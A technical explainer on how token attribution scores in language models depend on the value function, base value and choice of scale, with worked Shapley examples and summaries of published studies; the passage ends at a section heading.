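# Comparing token attribution scores across outputs and across language models

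## Attribution scores and what it means to compare them

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. They give each part of the input an attribution score, which is positive if that part raised the output and negative if it lowered it. In a language model, the parts are usually tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes. Researchers use these scores to find which words of a prompt led to an answer, or to check whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on the same words as the answer.

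Each set of attribution scores divides up a particular quantity, and that quantity differs from one output to the next and from one model to the next. Readers tend to compare scores freely, as they would lengths or weights, but they have to know what quantity each set divides to tell whether two scores are comparable.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives a vocabulary size of 200,000 for GPT-5. A program called a tokeniser cuts text into these tokens. In the post's example, it cuts "Is this the Krusty Krab?" into eight tokens, splitting both "Krusty" and "Krab" in two.

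The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through many layers of computation. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), a pseudocode description of the architecture behind most language models, writes the last step as $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_u e)$. Here $e$ is the final list of numbers at the current position and $W_u$ is a matrix with one row for each vocabulary token. The product $W_u e$ therefore holds one number per vocabulary token, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

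$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities.

For the Krusty Krab question, the most probable next token was "No", with a log-probability of about −1.02, or a probability of 36%. The model produces a longer answer by repeatedly appending a token to the text and computing new probabilities for the next one. A six-token answer therefore involves six predictions, each of which can have its own attribution scores.

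### The value function and the Shapley value

To explain one output token, let $N$ be the set of $n$ input tokens under study, and let $S$ be any subset of $N$. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's probability, log-probability or logit for the output token when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The base value $v(\varnothing)$ is the value when every token in $N$ is absent, and the total change is $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

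A language model has no built-in way to represent an absent token, so the analyst has to choose one. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) replaces each absent token with a padding token, while other methods delete the token or substitute a randomly drawn one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, defines the base value as the average prediction when no feature of the input is known. These are different value functions, and they can give different scores for the same model and text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls a Shapley value underdetermined if its author does not state the value function.

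The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the tokens are the players. Imagine revealing the input tokens to the model one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the value function moves as each token arrives. A token's Shapley value is the average of its movements over all possible orders. In the notation that Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use with small variations, the score of token $i$ is

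$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is the change that token $i$ causes when the tokens in $S$ are already present. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

Two tokens are enough to do the sum by hand. Take the prompt "New York" and the output token "City", and let the value function be the probability of "City". The figures here are invented:

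| Tokens present | Probability of "City" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.02 |
| "New" | 0.10 |
| "York" | 0.20 |
| "New" and "York" | 0.60 |

"New" and "York" can be added in only two orders. If "New" is added first, it raises the probability by 0.08, from 0.02 to 0.10, and "York" then raises it by 0.50. If "York" is added first, it raises the probability by 0.18, and "New" then raises it by 0.40. The Shapley value of "New" is the average of 0.08 and 0.40, which is 0.24, and that of "York" is the average of 0.50 and 0.18, which is 0.34.

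The two scores sum to 0.58, exactly the total change from 0.02 to 0.60. This holds for any number of tokens:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

Within any single order, the movements start at the base value and end at the full value, so they sum to the total change. Averaging over orders keeps the sum the same, so the scores also sum to the total change. If some scores are negative, the positive ones sum to more than the total change.

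The Shapley formula is the only way to divide the total that satisfies this property and three others. Interchangeable tokens receive equal scores, and a token that never changes the value of $v$ receives zero. The scores are also linear in $v$, so multiplying $v$ by ten multiplies every score by ten. Linearity determines which comparisons need an assumption about units.

### Removing one token, and Integrated Gradients

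A method that needs less computation removes one token at a time and records the drop, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, this takes about $n$ extra runs of the model. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) is an early example, applied to words and phrases as well as to a network's internal units.

Scores from one-token removal need not sum to the total change. In the example, removing "New" lowers the probability by 0.40 and removing "York" lowers it by 0.50. These scores sum to 0.90, although the probability rose by only 0.58, because each token gets credit for the part of the rise that needs both. Redundant tokens cause the opposite error. If either word alone had been enough to reach 0.60, removing one would change nothing, so both would score zero, while their Shapley values would be 0.29 each. *llmSHAP* (2025) treats one-token removal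 as the simplest form of attribution and the Shapley value as its more principled extension, largely for this reason.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$ and accumulates the gradients on the way:

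$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the output to be explained. For text, the inputs $x_i$ are the numbers in the token embeddings, and the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros. A token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral, which Sundararajan and colleagues say typically takes 20 to 300 calls to the model.

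These scores also sum to a total change, here $F(x) - F(x')$. This property is called completeness, and according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Two methods can produce the same total and still divide it differently. For the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with inputs 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the total is 216, which Sundararajan and Najmi divide into 170 and 46 using Shapley values and 180 and 36 using Integrated Gradients.

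Attribution scores depend just as much on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product $x_1 x_2$ with both inputs at 1, where two baselines produce different but equally valid scores. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input receives one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second input receives the full score of 1, because the first input doesn't change.

Completeness is proven for sufficiently smooth functions, and real models can fail to meet this condition. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the total change on OLMoE-1B-7B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Over 60 questions, the median gap was 56% of the total change with 20 integration steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Most of the gap came from the router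 switching sub-networks along the integration line, which causes jumps in the output that gradients don't capture. Holding the router's choices fixed reduced the median gap at 200 steps to 17%.

The rankings were more reliable than the sums. Nguyen found that, for 91% of the output tokens tested, removing input tokens in order of their scores degraded the output more than removing them at random. So scores may usefully rank the input tokens for one prediction while their sizes fail to account for the change in the output. That is tolerable for finding the most important word, but much less so for comparing sizes across predictions.

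### Exact values are out of reach for most prompts

The Shapley formula uses the value function for every subset of the input tokens, and $n$ tokens have $2^n$ subsets. Twenty tokens require about a million runs of the model, and Sarpong and Commey place the limit of exact calculation at roughly that point. A hundred tokens would require about $10^{30}$ runs.

The usual solution is to draw a random order, reveal the tokens in that order, record the movements, and repeat. A token's score is its average movement over the $M$ orders drawn. This estimate is unbiased (right on average), and its variance is proportional to $1/M$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Other estimators draw subsets and fit the scores by regression. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that averaging and regression estimators have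 a leading error of the same form, which depends on how the subsets are sampled and which approximating function is used.

Published work sometimes samples only a small number of token subsets. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) samples $2p + 1$ subsets for $p$ masked tokens, or 201 for a hundred-token prompt.

How much this matters is visible even in the two-token example. Someone who drew only the order "New", "York" would report 0.08 and 0.50. The other order gives 0.40 and 0.18, with the ranking reversed. The true difference between the two scores is 0.10, but the difference from a single random order has a standard deviation of 0.32, so it would take about a hundred random orders to bring the typical error down to a third of the difference. (Nobody would sample with two tokens, of course. With two hundred there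 is no choice.)

An additivity check cannot detect this error. The movements in each order sum to the total change, so estimates that average complete orders also sum to it exactly, even if $M$ is one. A set of scores can therefore pass the check even when the scores for individual tokens are badly wrong.

A random value function adds a separate source of noise. If the analyst has the model generate a new answer for each subset and grades that answer, the same subset can get different values on different runs. *llmSHAP* shows that some of the Shapley properties can then fail. Using the probability of a fixed output as the value avoids this problem, but only if the model's provider discloses probabilities. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* names GPT-5 and Claude as models whose providers did not.

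### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest comparison is between two input tokens for one output token, such as whether "York" contributed more to "City" than "New" did. Their scores, 0.34 and 0.24, are average changes in the same value function, so they share a unit, and they add up to the total of 0.58. Expressing the probability in per cent would change the scores to 34 and 24 but preserve their order and ratio, because the scores are linear in the value function. Taking logarithms of the probability can reorder the tokens, because it does not multiply every value by the same constant. The method was built for this kind of comparison. Lundberg and Lee define their framework for explaining one prediction from one input, and the formula only divides one total among the tokens that produced it. Sampling error and the choice of value function still affect the comparison, but it requires no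 further assumption about units.

Each output token of a model has its own value function, base value and total change. A six-token answer to the eight-token Krusty Krab question has 48 scores, which *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* arranges in a table of input tokens against output tokens. Additivity requires the eight scores for each output token to sum to that token's total change, but it does not constrain the six scores for each input token.

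Suppose that "New" scores 0.24 for "City" and 0.03 for a later token whose probability rose only from 0.01 to 0.05. "New" added eight times as much probability to "City", but it supplied three quarters of the later token's rise and only about 41% of the rise for "City". "New" therefore mattered more for "City" if a point of probability counts the same for both tokens, but less if each token's total rise counts as one unit. The Shapley properties give no reason to prefer either assumption. Parcalabescu and Frank met this problem when they compared the scores for a model's answer with those for its explanation. They note that the raw values depend on the size of the prediction and on the base value, and they rescale the scores before comparing them.

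The eligible inputs, meaning the tokens allowed to receive attribution, must also match. When the model predicts its sixth token, its input includes the first five tokens it generated. Nguyen argues that a score has no fixed meaning until its author states the quantity attributed, the output, what stays fixed, how the model generates the text and which inputs are eligible.

Comparing scores across two models relies even more on the same assumption about units. One result in the original theory, the consistency property of Lundberg and Lee, does apply across models. For any two models $f$ and $f'$, if the signed change in output from adding a token is at least as large in $f'$ as in $f$ for every subset of the other tokens, then the token's score is at least as high under $f'$. But this condition compares changes in the two models' outputs, so it assumes that the outputs share a scale. Nor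 does a higher score under $f'$ show that the signed change was larger in $f'$ in every context, or even in most.

Even scores in the same unit may not be directly comparable across models. Suppose a second model also gives "City" a probability of 0.60 after "New York", but 0.30 when both words are absent. Its scores must sum to 0.30, while the first model's sum to 0.58. The second model's scores could be about half the size because it makes less use of the prompt, or only because it gave "City" a high probability to begin with. We can't tell which from the raw scores.

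## Why scores change with the probability of the output token

The scores for an output token sum to its final value minus its base value. On the probability scale, the base value is never negative, so the scores cannot sum to more than the token's final probability. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.05 and would have given it almost none without the prompt. The input tokens' scores then sum to about 0.05. If the prompt had raised the probability from almost zero to 0.90, the scores would sum to about 0.90, which is eighteen times as much.

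The same limit applies to each score if adding an input token never lowers the output's probability, whichever other tokens are present. The changes in probability that the Shapley value averages are then all zero or positive, so no score can exceed the sum of the scores. If one word accounts for the output's entire rise in probability to 0.05, it scores 0.05. That score looks minor next to a score of 0.30 for a more likely output token, even though the first output would have had almost no chance without the word.

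### What the model predicts without the input

A high final probability does not guarantee large scores, because the scores sum to the final probability minus the base value. For example, if a long article ends with "the United States of" and the tokens under study are those in its earlier paragraphs, the model might give "America" a probability of 0.99 with those paragraphs and 0.98 without them. The scores would then sum to 0.01, a fifth of the total for the improbable token.

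Generated answers contain many tokens that are almost certain given the text before them. Once a model has written "Buenos", for example, "Aires" is almost certain whatever the question was. To score the prompt alone, an analyst keeps the generated text in place, so the base value for "Aires" is its probability after "Buenos" with the prompt removed. Nguyen notes that these scores sum to the prompt's contribution given the text already generated, not to the model's total behaviour at that step. The prompt can therefore score close to zero on "Aires" even if the question led the model to name the city.

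If the analyst removes all the text, the base value largely reflects a unigram prior, meaning a preference for tokens that are frequent in general. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds that language models lean on this prior when they have little context. Their reliance on it is strong at the start of a passage, then falls quickly to a plateau as coherent text accumulates. Within a family of models, the plateau is generally lower for larger models. Length alone does not explain the fall, because in prompts of similar length, reliance on the prior varied with how much the context revealed about the next token. A common word such as "the" should therefore start from a higher base value than a rare surname, and leave less to attribute at the same final probability.

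Scores can also be small when a model expects an answer so strongly that the input does little to change it. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked models 1,294 questions in six domains and supplied documents in which they had altered the answer, such as by multiplying a drug dose by ten. For three of the models, they compared the probability of the model's own answer, given without the document, with how often it adopted the document's answer instead. In all six domains, the models switched less often when their own answer was more probable.

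Wu and colleagues counted answers and did not compute attribution scores, but a document that fails to change the answer has probably not raised the altered figure's probability by much, which leaves little increase to divide among its tokens. The scores are small here because the final probability stayed low. They would also have been small if the document had agreed with the model, because the base value would already have been high.

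### The same evidence from three starting points

Scores can differ even if the input supplies exactly the same evidence in each case. A convenient measure of evidence is the change in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at a probability of 0.5. For a vocabulary token $k$ with logit $z_k$, the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = z_k - \log\sum_{j \neq k}\exp(z_j)$$

Raising the token's logit by 2 while keeping the other logits fixed therefore adds 2 to its log-odds. This multiplies its odds, $p/(1-p)$, by about 7.4, whatever their starting value.

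If one word in the prompt adds these 2 units and no other input token has any effect, the word's score equals the whole rise. The table gives this rise for three starting points, computed before rounding.

| Log-odds | Probability | Rise in probability | Rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −3 | 0.007 to 0.047 | 0.041 | 1.96 |
| −1 to +1 | 0.269 to 0.731 | 0.462 | 1.00 |
| +3 to +5 | 0.953 to 0.993 | 0.041 | 0.04 |

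On the probability scale, the word's score in the middle row is more than eleven times its score in either of the other two. On the log-probability scale, its score falls from row to row, and the score in the first row is about 47 times the score in the last. On the log-odds scale, its score is 2 in every row.

The derivatives explain both patterns. Writing $\ell$ for the log-odds,

$$\frac{dp}{d\ell} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\log p}{d\ell} = 1-p$$

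A small change in log-odds changes the probability most at $p = 0.5$, where the rate of change is 0.25, compared with about 0.05 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. For log-probability, the rate falls steadily from nearly 1 for an improbable token to nearly 0 for a certain one. So if the evidence is equal, the likelier of two output tokens always has a smaller score on the log-probability scale. On the probability scale, its score is larger if both tokens have probabilities below 0.5 and smaller if both are above.

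### Positive and negative scores cancel

Additivity fixes only the net sum of the scores, which weakens the limit considerably. For example, suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is not", the output token is "Paris", and the two tokens under study are "France" and "not". The probability of "Paris" is 0.02 with neither word, 0.80 with "France" alone, 0.01 with "not" alone and 0.05 with both (these figures are again invented).

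"France" raises the probability by 0.78 if it comes first and by 0.04 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.41. "Not" lowers it by 0.01 if it comes first and by 0.75 if it comes second, so its score is −0.38. The scores sum to 0.03, the total change in probability, but their absolute values sum to 0.79. In the earlier example, the absolute values for "City" summed to only 0.58, although its final probability of 0.60 was twelve times as high as this output's.

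If the positive scores sum to $P$ and the negative ones to $-Q$, the total change is $P - Q$ and the absolute total is $P + Q$. For an output whose probability rose, the absolute total exceeds the total change by $2Q$, and additivity does not constrain $Q$. The absolute total is therefore at least as large as the total change, and the two are equal only if there are no negative scores.

An output probability of 0.05 can mean that the prompt contains no evidence for the token, or strong evidence both for and against it. A small change in probability, such as from 0.98 to 0.99, may likewise result from two large opposite effects. Parcalabescu and Frank divide each score by the sum of the scores' absolute values, which is positive as long as any input token has a nonzero score. The total change, by contrast, can be zero even when the scores are large.

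### A tendency without a measured size

Likelier output tokens should tend to get larger scores on the probability scale if their base values are low and their positive and negative scores cancel little. How often real text meets these conditions is an empirical question, and no published study appears to have measured the correlation between an output token's probability and the size of its attribution scores in generative language models. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, repeat their earlier point that the sizes vary with output probabilities and base values, but do not report how strong the relation is.

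The closest direct evidence comes from classifiers. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) compared the predicted probabilities of several BERT-type models that classified legal texts with the sums of their attribution scores. The probabilities clustered near 1.0 for nearly all the models, while the attribution sums varied widely across datasets and models. On one dataset, two models trained for legal text had much larger positive sums than the ordinary BERT. High confidence evidently doesn't determine the attribution sum. But the comparison is between models that may have had different base values, so it can't show how scores change with probability within one model.

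*ConfPO* (2025) reports that the gradient of a token's log-probability tends to be smaller when the model is more confident in that token, in versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 8B. This matches the $1-p$ rate above. However, these gradients describe the effect of changing the model's weights, whereas attribution concerns its inputs, so the result is analogous but doesn't test how attribution scores behave.

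A simple, proper test would be to record the final probability, the base value and the absolute total for each output token. The relation between the final probability and the absolute total could then be examined separately for tokens with high and low base values, since a single correlation over all tokens would mix the two groups.

### Repeated evidence

Two outputs with the same base value and final probability can have scores of different sizes if the prompt states the evidence for one output once and the evidence for the other three times. If the three copies are interchangeable and together account for the whole rise from the base value to the final probability, each copy scores a third of that rise, so the largest score for that output is a third of what it would be with a single statement.

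By contrast, one-token removal can give every copy a score near zero. The 2023 blog post *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* gives an example in which a number appears in three places and the model uses the majority value, so changing any one barely affects the output. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which divides credit among cooperating AI agents, finds the same effect when each agent has a clone that can do its work.

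A milder form of this effect can occur without any repetition when the output is highly probable. If two words each independently add 1 unit of log-odds to a starting value of +3, together they raise the probability from 0.953 to 0.993. Removing either one lowers it by only 0.011, so the two removal scores sum to 0.023, although the words raised the probability by 0.041. If the starting value is −5, removing either word lowers the probability by 0.029, and the two scores sum to 0.059 for the same rise of 0.041. The Shapley value is 0.020 for each word in both cases. On the probability scale, one-token removal therefore makes independent words look redundant when the output is nearly certain and mutually dependent when it is improbable.

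Real documents often repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long illustrated documents, in which a chart's figure may appear again in the text and in the summary. They located the passages and charts that each established a required fact on its own, then took the questions that a model had answered correctly from material with at least one such copy. When they masked only the place that the benchmark lists as the evidence, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they masked every copy they had found, 20% to 53% stayed correct. If a fact's key words or figures appeared only in the listed place, masking that place left 11% to 33% of the answers correct.

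The samples are small, with 25 to 32 questions for each of the four models, and an AI model made the annotations, though two people checked a sample of them. But the gap of 41 to 56 percentage points is too large for these two problems to explain. For about half of these answers, removing the text in only one place would have made the evidence look unnecessary when the answer did depend on the fact.

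Yuan and colleagues also found that an attribution method based on removals splits the credit among the copies. The split doesn't show which copy the model used. A model might use only the first copy when all three are present, and use the others only when the first is missing. It would have the same value function and Shapley values as a model that always used all three.

### When the model already knows the answer

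Models still gave some of their answers after every known copy of the evidence was removed. GPT-6.1 Sol did so most often, keeping 53% of its answers. The annotations may have missed a few copies. The answers may also have come from the model's weights, which hold facts from training and aren't affected by removing input text. Knowledge in the weights acts as one more copy of the evidence, present in every subset of the input, including the empty one. It therefore raises the base value and leaves less to attribute to the input text.

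Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by fine-tuning three open-weight models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, on a collection of cybersecurity texts to teach them the facts. After fine-tuning, accuracy on multiple-choice questions without any supporting text rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B, so much of the relevant knowledge was now in the weights.

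For each of 1,987 questions, they assembled a context of six segments. Three came from the texts used in fine-tuning and three from a collection that the fine-tuning had left out. They then compared four attribution methods before and after fine-tuning:

- ContextCite removes random sets of segments and fits a linear model to the resulting log-probabilities of the answer.
- AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one segment at a time.
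- TracLLM repeatedly halves the context to search for important segments, scoring each part by its removal and by its effect when it stands alone.
- TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the answer with those of the context, and does not use the answer's probability.

After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted towards lower values, while those from TokenShapley changed only slightly. The first three methods use the log-probability of the answer. In a hypothetical example, a context that raises the answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.90 adds 0.81 to its log-probability. If the model then learns the fact during fine-tuning, the same context might raise the probability from 0.85 to 0.95, which adds only 0.11.

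The order of the segments also changed. Trinh and colleagues compared each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning, using a measure of agreement that equals 1 for identical rankings and gives the most weight to the top places.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
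| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orderings of six segments would score a little over 0.3 on average under this measure, so the lowest of these values are barely better than chance. Newly acquired knowledge may not explain all of the disagreement. ContextCite chooses which segments to remove at random, and fine-tuning can change how a model processes a text as well as what knowledge it stores. The segments also overlapped in content, and near-ties among overlapping segments can easily change order. In the original Qwen3 32B, the segment that TracLLM ranked highest was enough by itself to recover 86% of the accuracy gained from the full context, yet removing it lost only 25% of that gain.

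Trinh and colleagues treat the instability as a failure because they think a segment that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model's weights hold the same fact. That is a reasonable requirement for a tool that cites evidence. In their example, a passage of software documentation correctly states that a command works in one version of a program, but it gets a low score because the weights already held this fact. For a score defined by the change in the output, the lower value is correct, since the passage did make less difference. But a reader who mistook that small difference for a lack of support would discard a good source.

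They also tried to use the scores to label each segment as either new evidence or information already in the model's weights. None of the four methods was designed for this, so they wrote their own labelling rules. The best result was 52% correct, where guessing would give 50%. The rules for ContextCite and TracLLM also used a base value, which measures how well the model could produce the answer without the context. There is only one base value for the whole prompt, so it can show that the model didn't need the context, but not which of the six segments repeated what the model already knew.

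## Which quantity is attributed: probability, log-probability, logit or log-odds

Before computing scores, an analyst has to choose the number that the value function returns. The common choices are the output token's probability, log-probability, log-odds and logit. Some researchers instead use the difference between the output token's logit and a second token's. These quantities usually rise and fall together, but they can rank the same input tokens in different orders.

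### How the scales are related

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives the log-probability of vocabulary token $k$:

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

The second term, the log-normaliser, is the same for every token in the vocabulary. If $\nabla$ stands for the rates of change with respect to the input numbers, differentiating gives

$$\nabla \log p_k = \nabla z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j, \qquad \nabla p_k = p_k\,\nabla \log p_k$$

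The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the gradient of the token's own logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. Multiplying this by $p_k$ gives the gradient of the probability.

Suppose the vocabulary holds only "City", "Times" and "Hall", with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Increasing one of the input numbers raises the "City" and "Times" logits at a rate of 1 and does not change the "Hall" logit. The gradient of the "City" logit is therefore 1. Subtracting the probability-weighted average of the three logit gradients, 0.91, gives a gradient of 0.09 for the log-probability of "City". The gradient of its probability is 0.06. This input strongly supports "City" on the logit scale but barely matters on the other two, because it raises the "Times" logit just as much.

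Since the probabilities sum to 1, the same formula can take another form:

$$\nabla p_k = p_k \sum_{j \neq k} p_j\,(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_j)$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves this relation for Grad-CAM, a method that turns gradients into a heatmap over an image. A heatmap computed from one class's logit may highlight an object of another class, and subtracting the other class's heatmap removes that highlight. Attributing a probability therefore involves a comparison with every other class, in which the more probable classes count most.

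The gradient of the log-odds is $\nabla \log p_k$ divided by $1-p_k$, or 0.27 in the example. At a given input, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds differ only by a positive factor that is the same for all the input numbers. A method that uses only the gradient at the real input therefore ranks the input tokens in the same order on these three scales, though it may rank them differently on the logit scale.

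### What counts as an equal step

Each scale treats different changes as equal:

| Scale | Changes of equal size | Flattens | Diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Equal numbers of percentage points | Near 0 and near 1 | Nowhere |
| Log-probability | Equal multiplications of the probability | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Log-odds | Equal multiplications of the odds | Nowhere | Near 0 and near 1 |
| Logit | Equal additions to the token's own logit | At no fixed probability | At no fixed probability |
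| Difference of two logits | Equal multiplications of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities | Nowhere | When either token becomes vastly likelier than the other |

On the log-probability scale, a rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds 4.6, as much as a rise from 0.01 to 1. An output token can therefore have large attribution scores even if the model would still almost never produce it. Log-odds behave the same way near zero, and they also magnify small changes near one. A rise from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 4.6, about the same as a rise from 0.01 to 0.50. In generated text, where many tokens are almost certain, log-odds can give large scores to words that hardly affect what the model writes.

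Log-odds and log-probability are nearly equal for improbable outputs. They differ by only 0.01 at a probability of 0.01, and by less at smaller probabilities, so the choice between them matters mainly for likely tokens.

### The same values in three different orders

Taking logarithms never changes which of two probabilities is larger, but it can change which of two input tokens has the larger Shapley value. Consider three input tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, and these invented probabilities for an output token:

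| Tokens present | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.01 |
| *a* | 0.10 |
| *b* | 0.01 |
| *c* | 0.01 |
| *a*, *b* | 0.10 |
| *a*, *c* | 0.80 |
| *b*, *c* | 0.95 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.95 |

The Shapley values on three scales, using natural logarithms, are:

| Input token | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.177 | 1.88 | 2.20 |
| *b* | 0.207 | 0.82 | 1.78 |
| *c* | 0.557 | 1.86 | 3.57 |

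From highest to lowest score, the order is *c*, *b*, *a* for probability; *a*, *c*, *b* for log-probability; and *c*, *a*, *b* for log-odds. The log-probability scores of *a* and *c* are so close that sampling error could easily reverse their order. But *a* scores less than *b* on probability and more than twice as much as *b* on log-probability.

The six possible orders of arrival explain the reversal. Token *a* raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.10 in three of them and from 0.01 to 0.80 in one. Token *b* raises it from 0.01 to 0.95 in one order and from 0.80 to 0.95 in two. The two largest rises are similar on either scale, so the ranking depends on the smaller ones. In probability, the three small rises for *a* add up to 0.27 and the two for *b* to 0.30. In log-probability, they add up to 6.9 for *a* and 0.34 for *b*, because a tenfold rise is large on that scale wherever it starts.

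Both rankings are reasonable. If the question is what made the output conceivable at all, it makes sense to credit *a* for the tenfold rises. A rise from 0.80 to 0.95 matters more than one from 0.01 to 0.10 if the question is what made the output likely.

One-token removal cannot produce such a reversal on these three scales. The probability is 0.95 after removing *a*, 0.80 after removing *b* and 0.10 after removing *c*, and any increasing transformation keeps those values in the same order. The removal scores therefore rank *c* first, *b* second and *a* last on all three scales. Shapley values can change order because they average changes that start from different probabilities, and Integrated Gradients can do so because it adds up gradients from different points on a line.

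### A test on a language model

Nguyen tested how much Integrated Gradients rankings on OLMoE-1B-7B depend on which quantity is attributed. The model generated answers of up to 16 tokens to the first 120 questions in the validation set of Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. Nguyen attributed each generated token's logit, log-probability and probability separately, using a baseline of all-zero embeddings, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens by rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings.

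| Scales compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

Attributions of probability and log-probability agreed least, although each quantity is an increasing function of the other. A possible reason is that the output token may be very improbable along much of the line from the zero embeddings to the real input. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, gradients from that stretch are scaled down almost to zero in the probability attributions but count in full in the log-probability attributions.

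Some of the disagreement may also come from the large integration errors that Integrated Gradients makes on this model. Nguyen does not report how many steps the comparison used, or how closely two runs on the same scale would agree. The test covers only one attribution method and short answers from one model. It is good evidence that the choice of scale can reorder the tokens of real prompts, but the correlations are a poor guide to how much reordering to expect elsewhere.

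### Why raw logits have no common zero

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If that number is constant across inputs, it does not affect attributions either, because it cancels when the base value is subtracted from the final value. If it depends on the input, it can change the attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits preserves the probabilities and the training loss but adds $\nabla g(x)$ to the gradient of each logit. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

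The same argument applies to Shapley values. If a model is altered to add 3 to every logit whenever "New" is in the prompt, its probabilities don't change. But Shapley values are linear in the value function, so the logit score of "New" rises by 3 for every possible output token. Its scores for probability, log-probability and log-odds stay the same.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such an alteration to VGG19, an image classifier. They added up the activations in the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit. The classifications and the Grad-CAM heatmaps based on probabilities did not change, but the Grad-CAM heatmaps based on logits now highlighted the top left corner, whether the object was a football, a maze or a dog.

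That alteration was deliberate, so it does not show how large such shifts are in ordinary models. Lerma and Lucas note that further training would not remove the shift, because it does not affect the loss. They think two training runs could produce models that differ in this way, but they do not show two runs that did. Srinivas and Fleuret, by contrast, observe that logit gradients in ordinary image classifiers look sensible even though the classification task does not require it. Their explanation is that the logits also reflect how typical an image is of its class. In their experiments, training a classifier to model the images better made its gradients more informative, and training it to model them worse had the opposite effect.

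If that explanation is right, a logit score partly measures the input token's effect on how typical the text is, and only partly its effect on the choice of output. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that tests which delete parts of an input record the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the logit.

Subtracting the mean of all the logits from each one cancels any shared shift. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend a form of this and say that raw logits tend to work in practice. However, a centred logit compares the output token with the unweighted average over the vocabulary, so an implausible word fragment counts as much as the second most likely token.

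### Before or after the softmax

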